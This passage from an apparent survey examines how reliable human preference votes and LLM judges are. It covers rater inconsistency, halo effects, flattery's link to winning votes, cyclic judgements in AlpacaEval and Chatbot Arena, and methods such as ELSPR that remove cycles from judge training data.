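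Preference datasets seldom allow such a check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the most widely used ones rarely have the same person judge the same output twice, but they found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. This was one of 44 cases they selected because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it shows how large inconsistencies can be but not how common they are.

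How consistently people judge depends on the question as well as the rater. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rate the same pair again later in reverse order. The two ratings of overall similarity matched in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better.

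Votes could be highly consistent without measuring quality. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could repeat their choices perfectly while measuring different things, so their labels would have high reliability but doubtful validity.

People may also have little idea why they voted as they did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases, they were shown the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the swapped answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet.

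Wu's experiment is a reason to be cautious about the explanations that voters write, including the comments in HUMAINE. It does not show that people would choose differently a second time. Some may have noticed the swap without objecting, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of it.

### The halo effect

HUMAINE's ratings on its four dimensions overlap considerably with each other and with the overall choice. Prolific used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could account for many ratings. A single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings. If they had been unrelated, no single factor could have explained more than about 20%.

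Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which a general impression affects the ratings of particular qualities. Someone who likes a model's friendly tone might also rate it as more trustworthy. In a pilot study with 514 people, Petrova and colleagues tried to separate five qualities in the ratings but could not statistically distinguish task effectiveness from reasoning. This fits a halo effect, but the ratings would also move together if better models really were better at most things. Distinguishing these explanations would require answers that differ in only one quality, like those with planted errors.

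The 65% figure for variance measures how closely a person's ratings agree with each other, while the 66% figure for accuracy measures how well the conversation predicts the winner. Prolific also suggests that the match between them is probably not a coincidence, because a predictor can at best recover the general impression, but this does not follow. If participants chose a winner by flipping a coin and then favoured it on every dimension, one factor would explain all of the variance, but nobody could predict more than half of the votes.

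### Votes that involve a trade-off

Despite the halo effect, people do not always favor the same chatbot on every dimension. Prolific divided 48,864 decisive votes into three groups and compared people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how likely they were to use the winner again.

| Pattern | Share of votes | Would use again |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions favoured the winner, with at most one tie | About 42% | 4.52 |
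| Some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties | About 41% | 4.40 |
| At least one dimension favoured the loser | About 17% | 4.27 |

The last group contains about 8,300 votes. Some could be careless clicks, but others look like deliberate trade-offs, such as choosing the friendlier model even though it accomplished less. People may also adjust their ratings to fit their overall winner (the halo effect), which would hide further trade-offs.

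Trade-offs matter because a cycle is hard to produce without them. Suppose a rater orders three answers consistently on each dimension and never picks an answer that is worse on all of them. If A beats B and B beats C on every dimension, then A also beats C on every dimension, so the rater picks A over C and there is no cycle. A cycle therefore requires at least two of the three comparisons to include a dimension on which the winner is not ahead. In the earlier example with accuracy, clarity and brevity, all three comparisons do.

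Ties can act like the ignored differences in a lexicographic semiorder, so the middle group of votes could also make a cycle possible.

But a rater can make trade-offs without having cyclic preferences. One who adds up weighted scores, for example, is always transitive. To find out whether HUMAINE's participants are like this, Prolific would have to know how the same person chooses among three answers to the same messages. Participants saw only two models in each conversation, and Prolific did not test for cycles.

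Majority cycles are also possible, since people seem to have habitual ways of deciding. Among 9,681 people with two or more votes, those who had shown a particular pattern of ratings were on average 2.7 times as likely to show it again as expected by chance. If some people habitually put accuracy first and others put style first, their combined votes could form a cycle like that of Condorcet's panel.

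HUMAINE has too few votes to show by counting whether people's preferences form cycles. Its 51 chatbots form 1,275 pairs, with an average of about 40 decisive votes per pair. At that number, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about eight percentage points, so chance could easily reverse a narrow majority. The ranking in Petrova and colleagues' paper cannot show cycles either, because it uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties but still gives each chatbot a single strength.

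A better test would send each message to three models and have the participant compare all three pairs. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking raters for cycles instead of having them repeat their judgements. This would be a useful check on consistency, but it would count a real cyclic preference as unreliability, so repeated judgements are still needed to tell the two apart.

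### Flattery, substance and length

Prolific also used 49,383 votes to measure which features of an answer were associated with winning. A language model scored how well each answer achieved the user's goal, which Prolific calls substance, and how much it flattered or agreed with the user. The odds ratios below show how much the odds of winning change when one side leads by one standard deviation on a feature. The win rates assume the two sides would otherwise be evenly matched.

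| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Win rate | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

An odds ratio of 1.33 raises an even chance of winning to 57% (1.33/2.33). This pooled figure mixes the effect of flattery with differences between models, since a model that flatters more may win for other reasons. Controlling for model strength reduces the odds ratio to 1.12, which is a drop of about 60% in the effect on a logarithmic scale (from 0.285 to 0.113).

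The figures imply that models that flattered more also tended to win more. Prolific attributes this 60% to weak models that happen to flatter, but if the flattering models were mostly weak, they would lose more often, and pooling would make flattery look less effective than it is. Flattery may be one reason the more flattering models won, in which case controlling for strength removes part of its real effect and 1.12 is too low.

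Either way, substance had the larger effect and length did not help. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did prefer longer answers, perhaps because that experiment, unlike HUMAINE, did not separate length from substance. Confidence did help, since answers whose confidence better matched the evidence lost slightly more often (odds ratio 0.91). This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that people overlook errors in assertive answers.

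A language model scored all these features, and it may confuse flattery with ordinary warmth. The results are also only associations, because Prolific did not add flattery to otherwise identical answers.

### What a judge would learn from the votes

An LLM judge tuned to copy these votes would probably learn to reward flattery. It would be given the answers but not the strength of the models that wrote them, so it would learn something close to the pooled pattern. In that pattern, a lead of one standard deviation in substance adds 0.40 to the log odds of winning the vote, and the same lead in flattery adds 0.285, so an answer could make up for being one standard deviation worse in substance by being 1.4 standard deviations more flattering. With the controlled figures, it would have to be 2.2 standard deviations more flattering.

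Flattery and substance were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so flattery was not a useful sign of quality. Rewarding it would still make the judge agree with the voters more often, and a developer who used the votes as ground truth would mistake this for an improvement.

Checking the judge for cycles would not reveal a bias toward flattery, because that bias adds a fixed bonus to the scores of flattering answers and so would not make the judge's choices cyclic.

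The problem could grow as models become more alike, because even a small preference for flattery can decide the vote when two answers are equally good. Prolific found no sign that newer models flatter more, but the share of votes decided by surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9% between mid-2025 and 2026.

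## AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena: cyclic automated judges measured against human votes

HUMAINE's participants saw only two chatbots in each conversation, so nobody can check their choices for cycles. LLM judges are easier to test because researchers can have them compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) did this with AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for language models, then compared the judge's ranking of 20 models with a ranking based on human votes from Chatbot Arena.

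AlpacaEval gives every model the same 805 instructions. GPT-4-Turbo then compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, which is also GPT-4-Turbo, and names the better one with a single letter. AlpacaEval averages the probability that the judge assigns to the letter for the model's answer over all instructions, and ranks the models by the resulting win rate. It never compares two models directly unless one of them is the baseline.

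Xu and colleagues instead had the judge compare the 20 models with one another. They showed it each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the four results to reduce position bias.

### Cycles and ties

If the average fell between 47.5% and 52.5%, Xu and colleagues called the comparison a tie. With ties, a judge can be inconsistent without producing a cycle, for example by preferring A to B and B to C but rating A and C equal. Three comparisons with three possible outcomes each can produce 27 patterns. Thirteen of these fit a ranking that allows ties, and only two of the other 14 are cycles.

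The paper's headline rates count all 14 patterns. By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo on 20.9% to 22.9%. Xu and colleagues repeated the count without ties, so that any lead, however small, decided the pair. Only cycles then count as non-transitive, and the rates are much lower.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
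|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B) | 4.0% | 0.25% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One strong, two similar (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.25% |
| Two similar, one weak (Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

A judge that flipped a coin would produce a cycle on 25% of instructions, almost nine times GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate. A judge that chose at random between a win, a loss and a tie would be inconsistent in 14 of the 27 possible combinations of outcomes, or 52%. GPT-4-Turbo is far from guessing by either measure. By the p(1 − p) rule, a judge with a fixed ranking that erred on 3% of comparisons would produce as many cycles as GPT-4-Turbo did with similar models.

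GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo when inconsistencies involving ties are counted, but it produced about as many cycles. This is because its strong position bias produced many ties. It tended to favour the same position even when the answers were swapped, so its averages over the two orders clustered around 50% and most pairs were ties. A judge that ties 92% of pairs and chooses at random in the rest will be inconsistent on about 21% of triples, but nearly all of these will be two ties and one win rather than cycles.

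Without the tie zone, tiny leads decide most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons. If those leads were random, about a quarter of the triples would be cyclic, but no more than 2% were. Xu and colleagues suggest that other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided these comparisons. As shown earlier, a bias that adds a fixed bonus to each answer cannot create a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's low cycle rate may therefore reflect a consistent bias rather than good judgement.

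### Similar answers and position bias

GPT-4-Turbo produced two cycles in 805 instructions when the three models were far apart and 23 when they were similar. Across all 20 models, Xu and colleagues likewise found the most inconsistency when the models had nearly equal win rates. Random error would produce this pattern, since a judge errs most often on close pairs, but a real cyclic preference would also be easiest to see there.

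To study position bias, they set apart the instructions on which the judge favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions had at least one pair where the preferred answer changed with the order. GPT-4-Turbo was more consistent, but with three similar models it kept its preference in only 59% to 62% of comparisons for each pair.

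The next table shows the cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements of those similar models under four prompts. Some prompts asked the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing, and some gave it a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

| Prompt | Instructions with no change of preference | Cycles among these | Cycles among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 1 | 22 |
| Choose with a checklist | 227 | 0 | 23 |
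| Reason first | 301 | 1 | 46 |
| Reason first, with a checklist | 268 | 5 | 47 |

Under the standard prompt, cycles made up 0.5% of the first group and 3.7% of the second. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but is not their only cause. The figures support the association but cannot isolate the effect of position, because verdicts on close pairs are more likely both to change with the order and to form cycles. Closeness could therefore explain much of the difference.

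The evidence for cycles without position bias is thin because it rests on a single instruction under the standard prompt. The five cycles found with reasoning and a checklist are more persuasive, but they still occur in fewer than 2% of the 268 instructions. Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to the judge valuing different qualities in different comparisons, but they did not test this explanation directly.

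Reasoning increased the number of instructions with stable preferences from 217 to 301, but it also increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that reasoning makes severe position bias more common and pushes a judge's probabilities towards certainty. More stable preferences and more severe position bias are compatible if reasoning makes a judge change its preference less often but by a larger amount.

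A judge's probabilities are useful when researchers combine its results from the two answer orders. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Turning each probability into a choice gives one vote for each answer, a tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. For one small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, averaging before choosing raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled better.

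Xu and colleagues averaged in this way. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent patterns, ties included, than showing each pair in one random order. The reduction was smallest for the three similar models, where inconsistency was most common.

### How later studies count cycles

Cycle rates in later studies of LLM judges range from under 1% to 67%, mainly because the studies count different things. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents. They report both the share of triples that were cyclic and the share of documents with at least one cyclic triple. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) uses the second kind of measure, the share of comparison sets that contain any cycle.

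In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. They call a triple testable only if two of the choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B beats both A and C, for example, the choice between A and C cannot complete a cycle. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) likewise looks for cases where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C.

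| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Rate for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama 3.1 70B | Cyclic triples (coherence) | 0.8% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | GPT-4o mini | Cyclic triples (coherence) | 1.4% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Qwen 2.5 72B | Cyclic triples (coherence) | 2.2% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Mistral Small 3.1 | Cyclic triples (coherence) | 4.1% | 25% |
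| Gupta and Kumar | All four | Documents with any cycle | 33% to 67% | Almost 100% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Violations, apparently among testable triples | 4.7% | 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Same | 12.2% | 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | 15.3% | 50% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3 8B | Violations after A over B and B over C | 10.8% | 50% |

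Many documents can contain a cycle even when few triples are cyclic. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a judge with 0.8% cyclic triples, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B, produces an average of 0.45 per document. If these were scattered at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one cycle. The actual share for Llama 3.1 70B was 33%. Adding more summaries per document also raises this share, even if the judge is no less consistent.

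Some judges' cycles were more concentrated in particular documents. Mistral Small produced none on half of the documents, but on one document 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, close to the maximum possible of 20. A user who saw only an average of 4.1% would not know about that document.

Counting only testable triples also raises the rate. A cycle links up whichever answer is in the middle, but a transitive triple does so only if the second-best answer is in the middle. With the answers in random order, this happens a third of the time. If r is the violation rate among testable triples, the share of all triples that are cyclic is

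r / (3 − 2r).

This formula converts the rates that Jahan and colleagues report to 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples, and the rate for Llama 3 8B to 3.9%. The conversion is tentative because they do not state their denominator clearly. If the conversion is right, the judges in all these studies have similar cycle rates, between about 1% and 6%. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

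Gupta and Kumar also tested whether removing cycles made the judges agree more with people. They reordered the systems with the minimum feedback arc set, the method Lopez applied to translation systems, and compared the result with a ranking by human coherence scores. For one judge, this put one more of the 28 pairs of systems in the human order than ranking by simple win rate did, and for another it put one fewer. It made no difference for the other two judges.

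### Rankings that change with the baseline

A judge's preferences can be cyclic on single instructions without producing cycles between models overall. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycle in any of the 1,140 triples formed by the 20 models. Cycles on different instructions presumably cancelled out or were too rare to matter. When they used one random order and a single call per comparison, a cycle did appear: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

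Even without cycles, the choice of baseline changed the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and an average of 61% kept the same rank between any two. Keeping an exact rank is hard when several models are close, but a reliable ranking should not depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

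For example, suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. These preferences are transitive, with A on top.

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 40% | A, B, C |
| B | 55% | 50% | 35% | A, B, C |
| C | 60% | 65% | 50% | B, A, C |

With C as the baseline, B ranks first because it beats C by more than A does. Ranking models against a fixed baseline therefore requires more than transitivity, because the better of two models must also do better against every possible baseline.

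Xu and colleagues designed a measure for these softer inconsistencies, which they call soft non-transitivity deviation. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict one win rate from the other two:

log odds of A over B = log odds of A over C − log odds of B over C.

If A beats C at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, A should beat B at odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. The deviation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed win rates, averaged over all three pairs. It is zero when the two rates agree. On single instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's deviation ranged from 0.11 for models that were far apart to 0.14 for similar ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was about 0.26 throughout.

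This measure distinguishes a narrow reversal from a complete one. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a count of cycles treats a 49% preference for A over C the same as 0%. But the measure tests the Bradley–Terry formula rather than transitivity. A judge that picks the better answer 90% of the time on every pair has a transitive order, but the formula predicts that A should beat C 98.8% of the time, so the judge's deviation is not zero.

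The paper's example has no cycle either. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against GPT-4o was 50%, and GPT-4o's against Claude 3 Opus was 68%, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It actually won 72% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, although the two tie when compared directly.

### The round-robin tournament

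Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament to remove the dependence on a baseline. They compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results to get scores. Because every pair is compared on the same instructions, this gives the same order as ranking the models by average win rate. In the example above, A averages 57.5%, B 55% and C 37.5%, so the ranking is A, B, C.

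They tested the result against Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same 20 models, using Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. Kendall's is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. They calculated both correlations with and without length control, a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall |
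|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Tournament | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, length control | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Tournament, length control | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The tournament improved agreement with Arena in both cases, but the gain with length control is small, with 177 of the 190 pairs of models in Arena's order instead of 173. Nearly all of the rise in Spearman's correlation comes from two models. Qwen1.5-72B, 11th in Arena, fell from seventh to ninth, and Yi-Large, sixth in Arena, fell from third to fourth.

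Length control raised Spearman's correlation much more, by 13.6 points for the fixed baseline. Part of that gain may come from the Arena ranking Xu and colleagues chose, which adjusts the human votes for style, including length. A length-controlled judge should agree better with that ranking.

The tournament's gain is also weak evidence that cycles had harmed the old ranking, because there were no cycles among the 20 models. The gain more likely came from averaging over 19 opponents instead of relying on one. If there had been a cycle, the Bradley–Terry fit would have hidden it rather than resolved it.

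A full tournament among 20 models requires judging 190 pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a shorter version in which a new model first plays a random opponent and then repeatedly plays whichever remaining model has the closest score. A model joining 20 others plays five opponents instead of 20. Without length control, the shorter version agreed with Arena almost as well as the full tournament.

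### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

All of these correlations treat Arena's ranking as the ground truth. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that visitors type any prompt they like, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad. Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 users cast around 240,000 votes on some 50 models.

Arena turns these votes into Bradley–Terry scores. It gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs so that popular match-ups do not dominate. It also reports a confidence interval for each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals can therefore share a rank, as systems in the same WMT cluster do.

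Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong, and they use a method that gives valid confidence intervals for large samples even if it is. These intervals are for the model's best-fitting scores. If the majority votes formed a cycle, the published ranking would still be transitive, and more votes would make the scores more precise without revealing the cycle.

The more elaborate models in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) cannot represent a majority cycle either. Ameli and colleagues note that Arena had counted each tie as half a win for both chatbots. Their models predict ties far more accurately and allow the performance of different chatbots to be correlated. But all of the models still give each chatbot a single average score, and in any pair the chatbot with the higher average is more likely to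 win than to lose, so the predicted majority preferences always follow the ranking of those averages.

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check a sample of Arena votes with the help of search engines. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These checks support using the votes as a rough measure of quality, but they can't detect cycles because they compare only one pair of answers at a time.

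### Whether human cycles limit the correlation

Xu and colleagues warn that human biases may make Arena's preferences non-transitive, "fundamentally limiting the achievable alignment" between judges and people. The limit holds for agreement on single choices, because a judge with a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one human choice in every cycle.

That limit does not apply to the correlations in their paper, because they compare two rankings, which can always agree perfectly. Suppose that voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that Arena's fit ranks them A, B, C. A judge that produces the same order will have a correlation of 100%, although most voters disagree with it about A and C. Cyclic votes therefore do not by themselves prevent a high correlation, so a high correlation is not evidence that human votes are transitive.

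Arena's ranking also depends on the method used to compute it. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared four methods on 244,978 Arena match-ups between 57 models. One was Elo, which Arena itself had used before switching to Bradley–Terry scores. Elo updates the ratings after every vote:

new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k sets how far one vote can move a rating. Because the updates happen one at a time, the order of the votes affects the final ratings. On a smaller dataset, Daynauth and colleagues averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 random orders, and when they repeated the process, two models swapped places in the ranking.

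The other methods were Glicko, which extends Elo with a measure of uncertainty, and a Markov chain, which ranks models by where imaginary walkers end up if they usually move towards the winner of each match. On the Arena data, the Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, while the Elo and Markov chain rankings had a correlation of 0.74. These figures come from a different set of models, but they suggest that a judge's correlation with Arena could change by more than the rise from 0.950 to 0.964 if Arena changed its formula.

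None of the four methods was best on every measure. The Bradley–Terry ranking preserved 77% of the cases in which a majority preferred one model to a second and the second to a third, compared with 68% for Elo. But Elo predicted the results of new matches better: its F1 score was 0.90 and Bradley–Terry's was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Daynauth and colleagues still advise against Elo because it is unstable, and recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of matches.

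### Majority cycles in Arena votes

Daynauth and colleagues also counted majority cycles, in which model A beat model B, B beat C, and C beat A, each in more than half of the pair's comparisons.

| Dataset | Models | Match-ups | Possible triples | Majority cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57 | 244,978 | 29,260 | 393 | 1.3% |
| SLAM | 11 | 2,858 | 165 | 19 | 11.5% |

SLAM is a smaller dataset in which reviewers compared answers to questions about specific tasks, with a similar number of comparisons for every model. Arena's share of cyclic triples is probably an underestimate, because some of its models were compared far more often than others, and a triple cannot count as a cycle if any two of its models were never compared. In the Arena release that Xing studied, only 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models had at least 100 decisive votes.

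Human votes on chatbots therefore do contain majority cycles, but the count alone does not show that these cycles would remain with more votes. Daynauth and colleagues compared the count with the number expected if every result were a coin flip, about 7,300 for 57 models and 41 for 11. They found significantly fewer cycles in both datasets and concluded that the inconsistencies are not due to poor judges.

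That test shows only that the votes have some order. Xing applied the stricter test described earlier to the smaller Arena release and found a small excess of cyclic structure, but did not count cycles.

SLAM's higher share could easily be noise. Its reviewers made about 52 comparisons per pair, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about seven percentage points. The much larger Arena dataset averages about 150 comparisons per pair, but many pairs had fewer, so chance can still reverse the result between two similar models.

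### Evidence from the same person

Even a reliable count of majority cycles would not show whether any voter has cyclic preferences. Arena's 90,000 users cast fewer than three votes each on average, usually on different prompts. To judge all three pairings of three models, a user would have to enter the same prompt three times and happen to get a different pairing each time. Even then, the models might write new answers each time, so the user would not be comparing the same three texts.

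No published study appears to report how often the same people give cyclic preferences when they compare all three pairs among three language model answers. The gambling experiments and the cycle rates of LLM judges cannot substitute for this rate, because gambles are not written answers and LLM judges may make different errors from people.

Some datasets contain constructed cycles that could be mistaken for direct evidence of human cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds a "cyclic preference dataset" from existing ratings of answers to the same prompts by changing the criterion between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Nobody expressed those three preferences as overall choices, but the dataset is useful for testing whether a reward model can represent a cycle.

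The same problem could affect a study of real raters. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* points out that a rater might prefer sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, then prefer C to A for its fluency. It treats this as a failure to apply fixed criteria. But if the rater was asked only which answer is better, changing criteria is not a mistake, and the resulting cycle is what a researcher would want to detect. Asking for reasons after each choice might help identify such cases, although Wu's experiment with swapped answers shows that people's reasons can be unreliable.

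Other datasets contain no cycles because of how their creators derived the preferences. More than 95% of the 1.3 million human preferences that Jahan and colleagues collected come from SHP-2, a dataset of posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, one comment counts as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Scores and posting times are both transitive, so preferences derived from them can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

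*WorldJen* (2026), a study of video models, comes closer to the design that is needed. Seven people cast 2,696 votes on videos from six models, covering all 750 combinations of prompt and model pair. Six models form 15 pairs, which implies 50 prompts and 1,000 triples of videos. On average, each person judged about half of the combinations. If the study assigned these at random, each person would have judged all three pairs in about 135 triples. That is enough for a first count of cycles in individual people's votes, but not enough to tell real cycles from random error.

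## ELSPR: removing comparisons that form cycles

Nobody has yet counted how often one person's choices among three chatbot answers form a cycle, but people have checked comparisons where an LLM judge's choices did. Developers often train a small judge on a larger judge's choices, so the small judge can learn the larger one's cycles too. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the comparisons that formed cycles from a judge's training data, then asked people to judge both the removed and the remaining ones. They argue that cycles stem largely from ambiguous pairs in the training data.

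The method has four steps:

1. For each question, draw a graph with one point per answer and an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one in every comparison.
2. Find the groups of answers that cycles tie together. In such a group, called a strongly connected component, you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows.
3. Discard the comparisons that cause the cycles.
4. Train a judge on the rest.

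Suppose a judge compares every pair of five answers. A beats all the others, and E loses to all the others. Among the remaining three, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so the component is B, C and D. Seven of the ten comparisons involve A or E and cannot be part of any cycle, and the other three form the cycle.

The graph does not show which of those three comparisons is wrong, if any. The same is true of larger components, because every comparison in them belongs to a cycle. Any rule that discards only some of these comparisons needs a further assumption, such as that the best ranking contradicts the fewest choices.

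### Components and cyclic triples

ELSPR measures non-transitivity by these components, which can give a much higher figure than counting cyclic triples. Suppose a judge ranks eight answers in perfect order except that it prefers the last to the first. Six of the 56 triples are cyclic (11%), but all eight answers belong to one component. With 20 answers, the same reversal makes 1.6% of triples cyclic and still puts all 20 in one component.

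The 67.96% figure for the judge Qwen2.5-Max is therefore not comparable with the cycle rates given earlier for other judges. It cannot be a share of cyclic triples, because at most half of the triples can be cyclic when there are four or more answers and no ties.

On the AlpacaEval benchmark, training on the filtered data reduced non-transitivity by 13.8% and structural entropy, a measure of how unclear the order in the graph is, by 0.088. One comparison can create or break up a whole component, so a large change in non-transitivity may come from only a few changed choices. Greater consistency also does not make a judge more accurate, since a judge that always picks the longer answer produces no cycles, even when that answer is worse.

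### The human check

The comparison with human judgement is more informative.

| | Discarded comparisons | Kept comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters agreed with each other | 34.4% | 52.6% |
| The model agreed with people | 51.2% | 80.6% |

The two rows must measure agreement differently, so they shouldn't be compared directly. If the model had agreed with each of two raters on 80.6% of the kept comparisons, it would have differed from each on 19.4%, and the raters would have agreed with each other on at least 61.2%. They agreed on only 52.6%. The model's choices may have been compared with a majority vote, for example, or the first row may count agreement only when several raters all made the same choice.

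Chance agreement also depends on the number of raters and options. Two raters who guess between two answers agree 50% of the time, or 33% if they can also call a tie and use all three options equally often. Three guessing raters are unanimous 25% of the time with two options and 11% with three. The 34.4% therefore doesn't mean that the raters did worse than guessing. The useful evidence is the gap within each row, which is 18 points in the first and 29 in the second.

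### How much random error explains

Random errors by the model could produce most of the gap in the second row, even if people agreed perfectly and every pair were equally difficult. Suppose that the model picks the better answer with probability p on each of three pairs. As shown earlier, a cycle contains either two right choices, with probability p²(1 − p), or one, with probability p(1 − p)². The average share of right choices in a cycle is therefore

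[2p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] / [3p(1 − p)] = (1 + p)/3.

If p is 77%, 59% of the choices in cyclic triples are right, compared with 81% in transitive ones, even though every pair is equally hard. This is only a rough comparison because ELSPR's components can contain more than three answers, but it shows that selecting cycles also selects for the model's errors.

The gap in the first row is harder to explain this way, because the model's errors cannot make people disagree with each other. If its cycles had fallen on random pairs, raters should have agreed about equally often on discarded and kept comparisons. Their lower agreement on the discarded ones suggests that the cycles occur among pairs that people also find close or contested.

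Low agreement between raters counts against the idea that the model had copied a cycle that most people share, because raters who all had the same cyclic preference would agree on every pair. It does not show that any rater's preferences were cyclic. The three raters in Condorcet's example all have transitive orders, but any two of them agree on only one of the three pairs. Low agreement could mean that people rank the answers differently or that they can barely tell them apart.

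It also does not show that the discarded labels were errors. The model agreed with people on 51.2% of the discarded comparisons, so about half of the discarded labels were right by the human standard. When people disagree about a pair, a label can also accurately record one person's preference while conflicting with another's. Removing such labels may make the training data more consistent but also underrepresent disagreement.

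Filtering a test set this way would be riskier than filtering training data. If a fifth of the test comparisons were like the discarded ones and the rest like the kept ones, the model's agreement with people would be 75%. Deleting that fifth would raise agreement to 81% without any change in the model.

### Combining several judges

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* also removes cycles, but uses several judges. Its method, PGED, combines their preference graphs into one and then removes noise until no cycle remains. With PGED, a group of small judges that included Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B outperformed the much larger Qwen2 72B.

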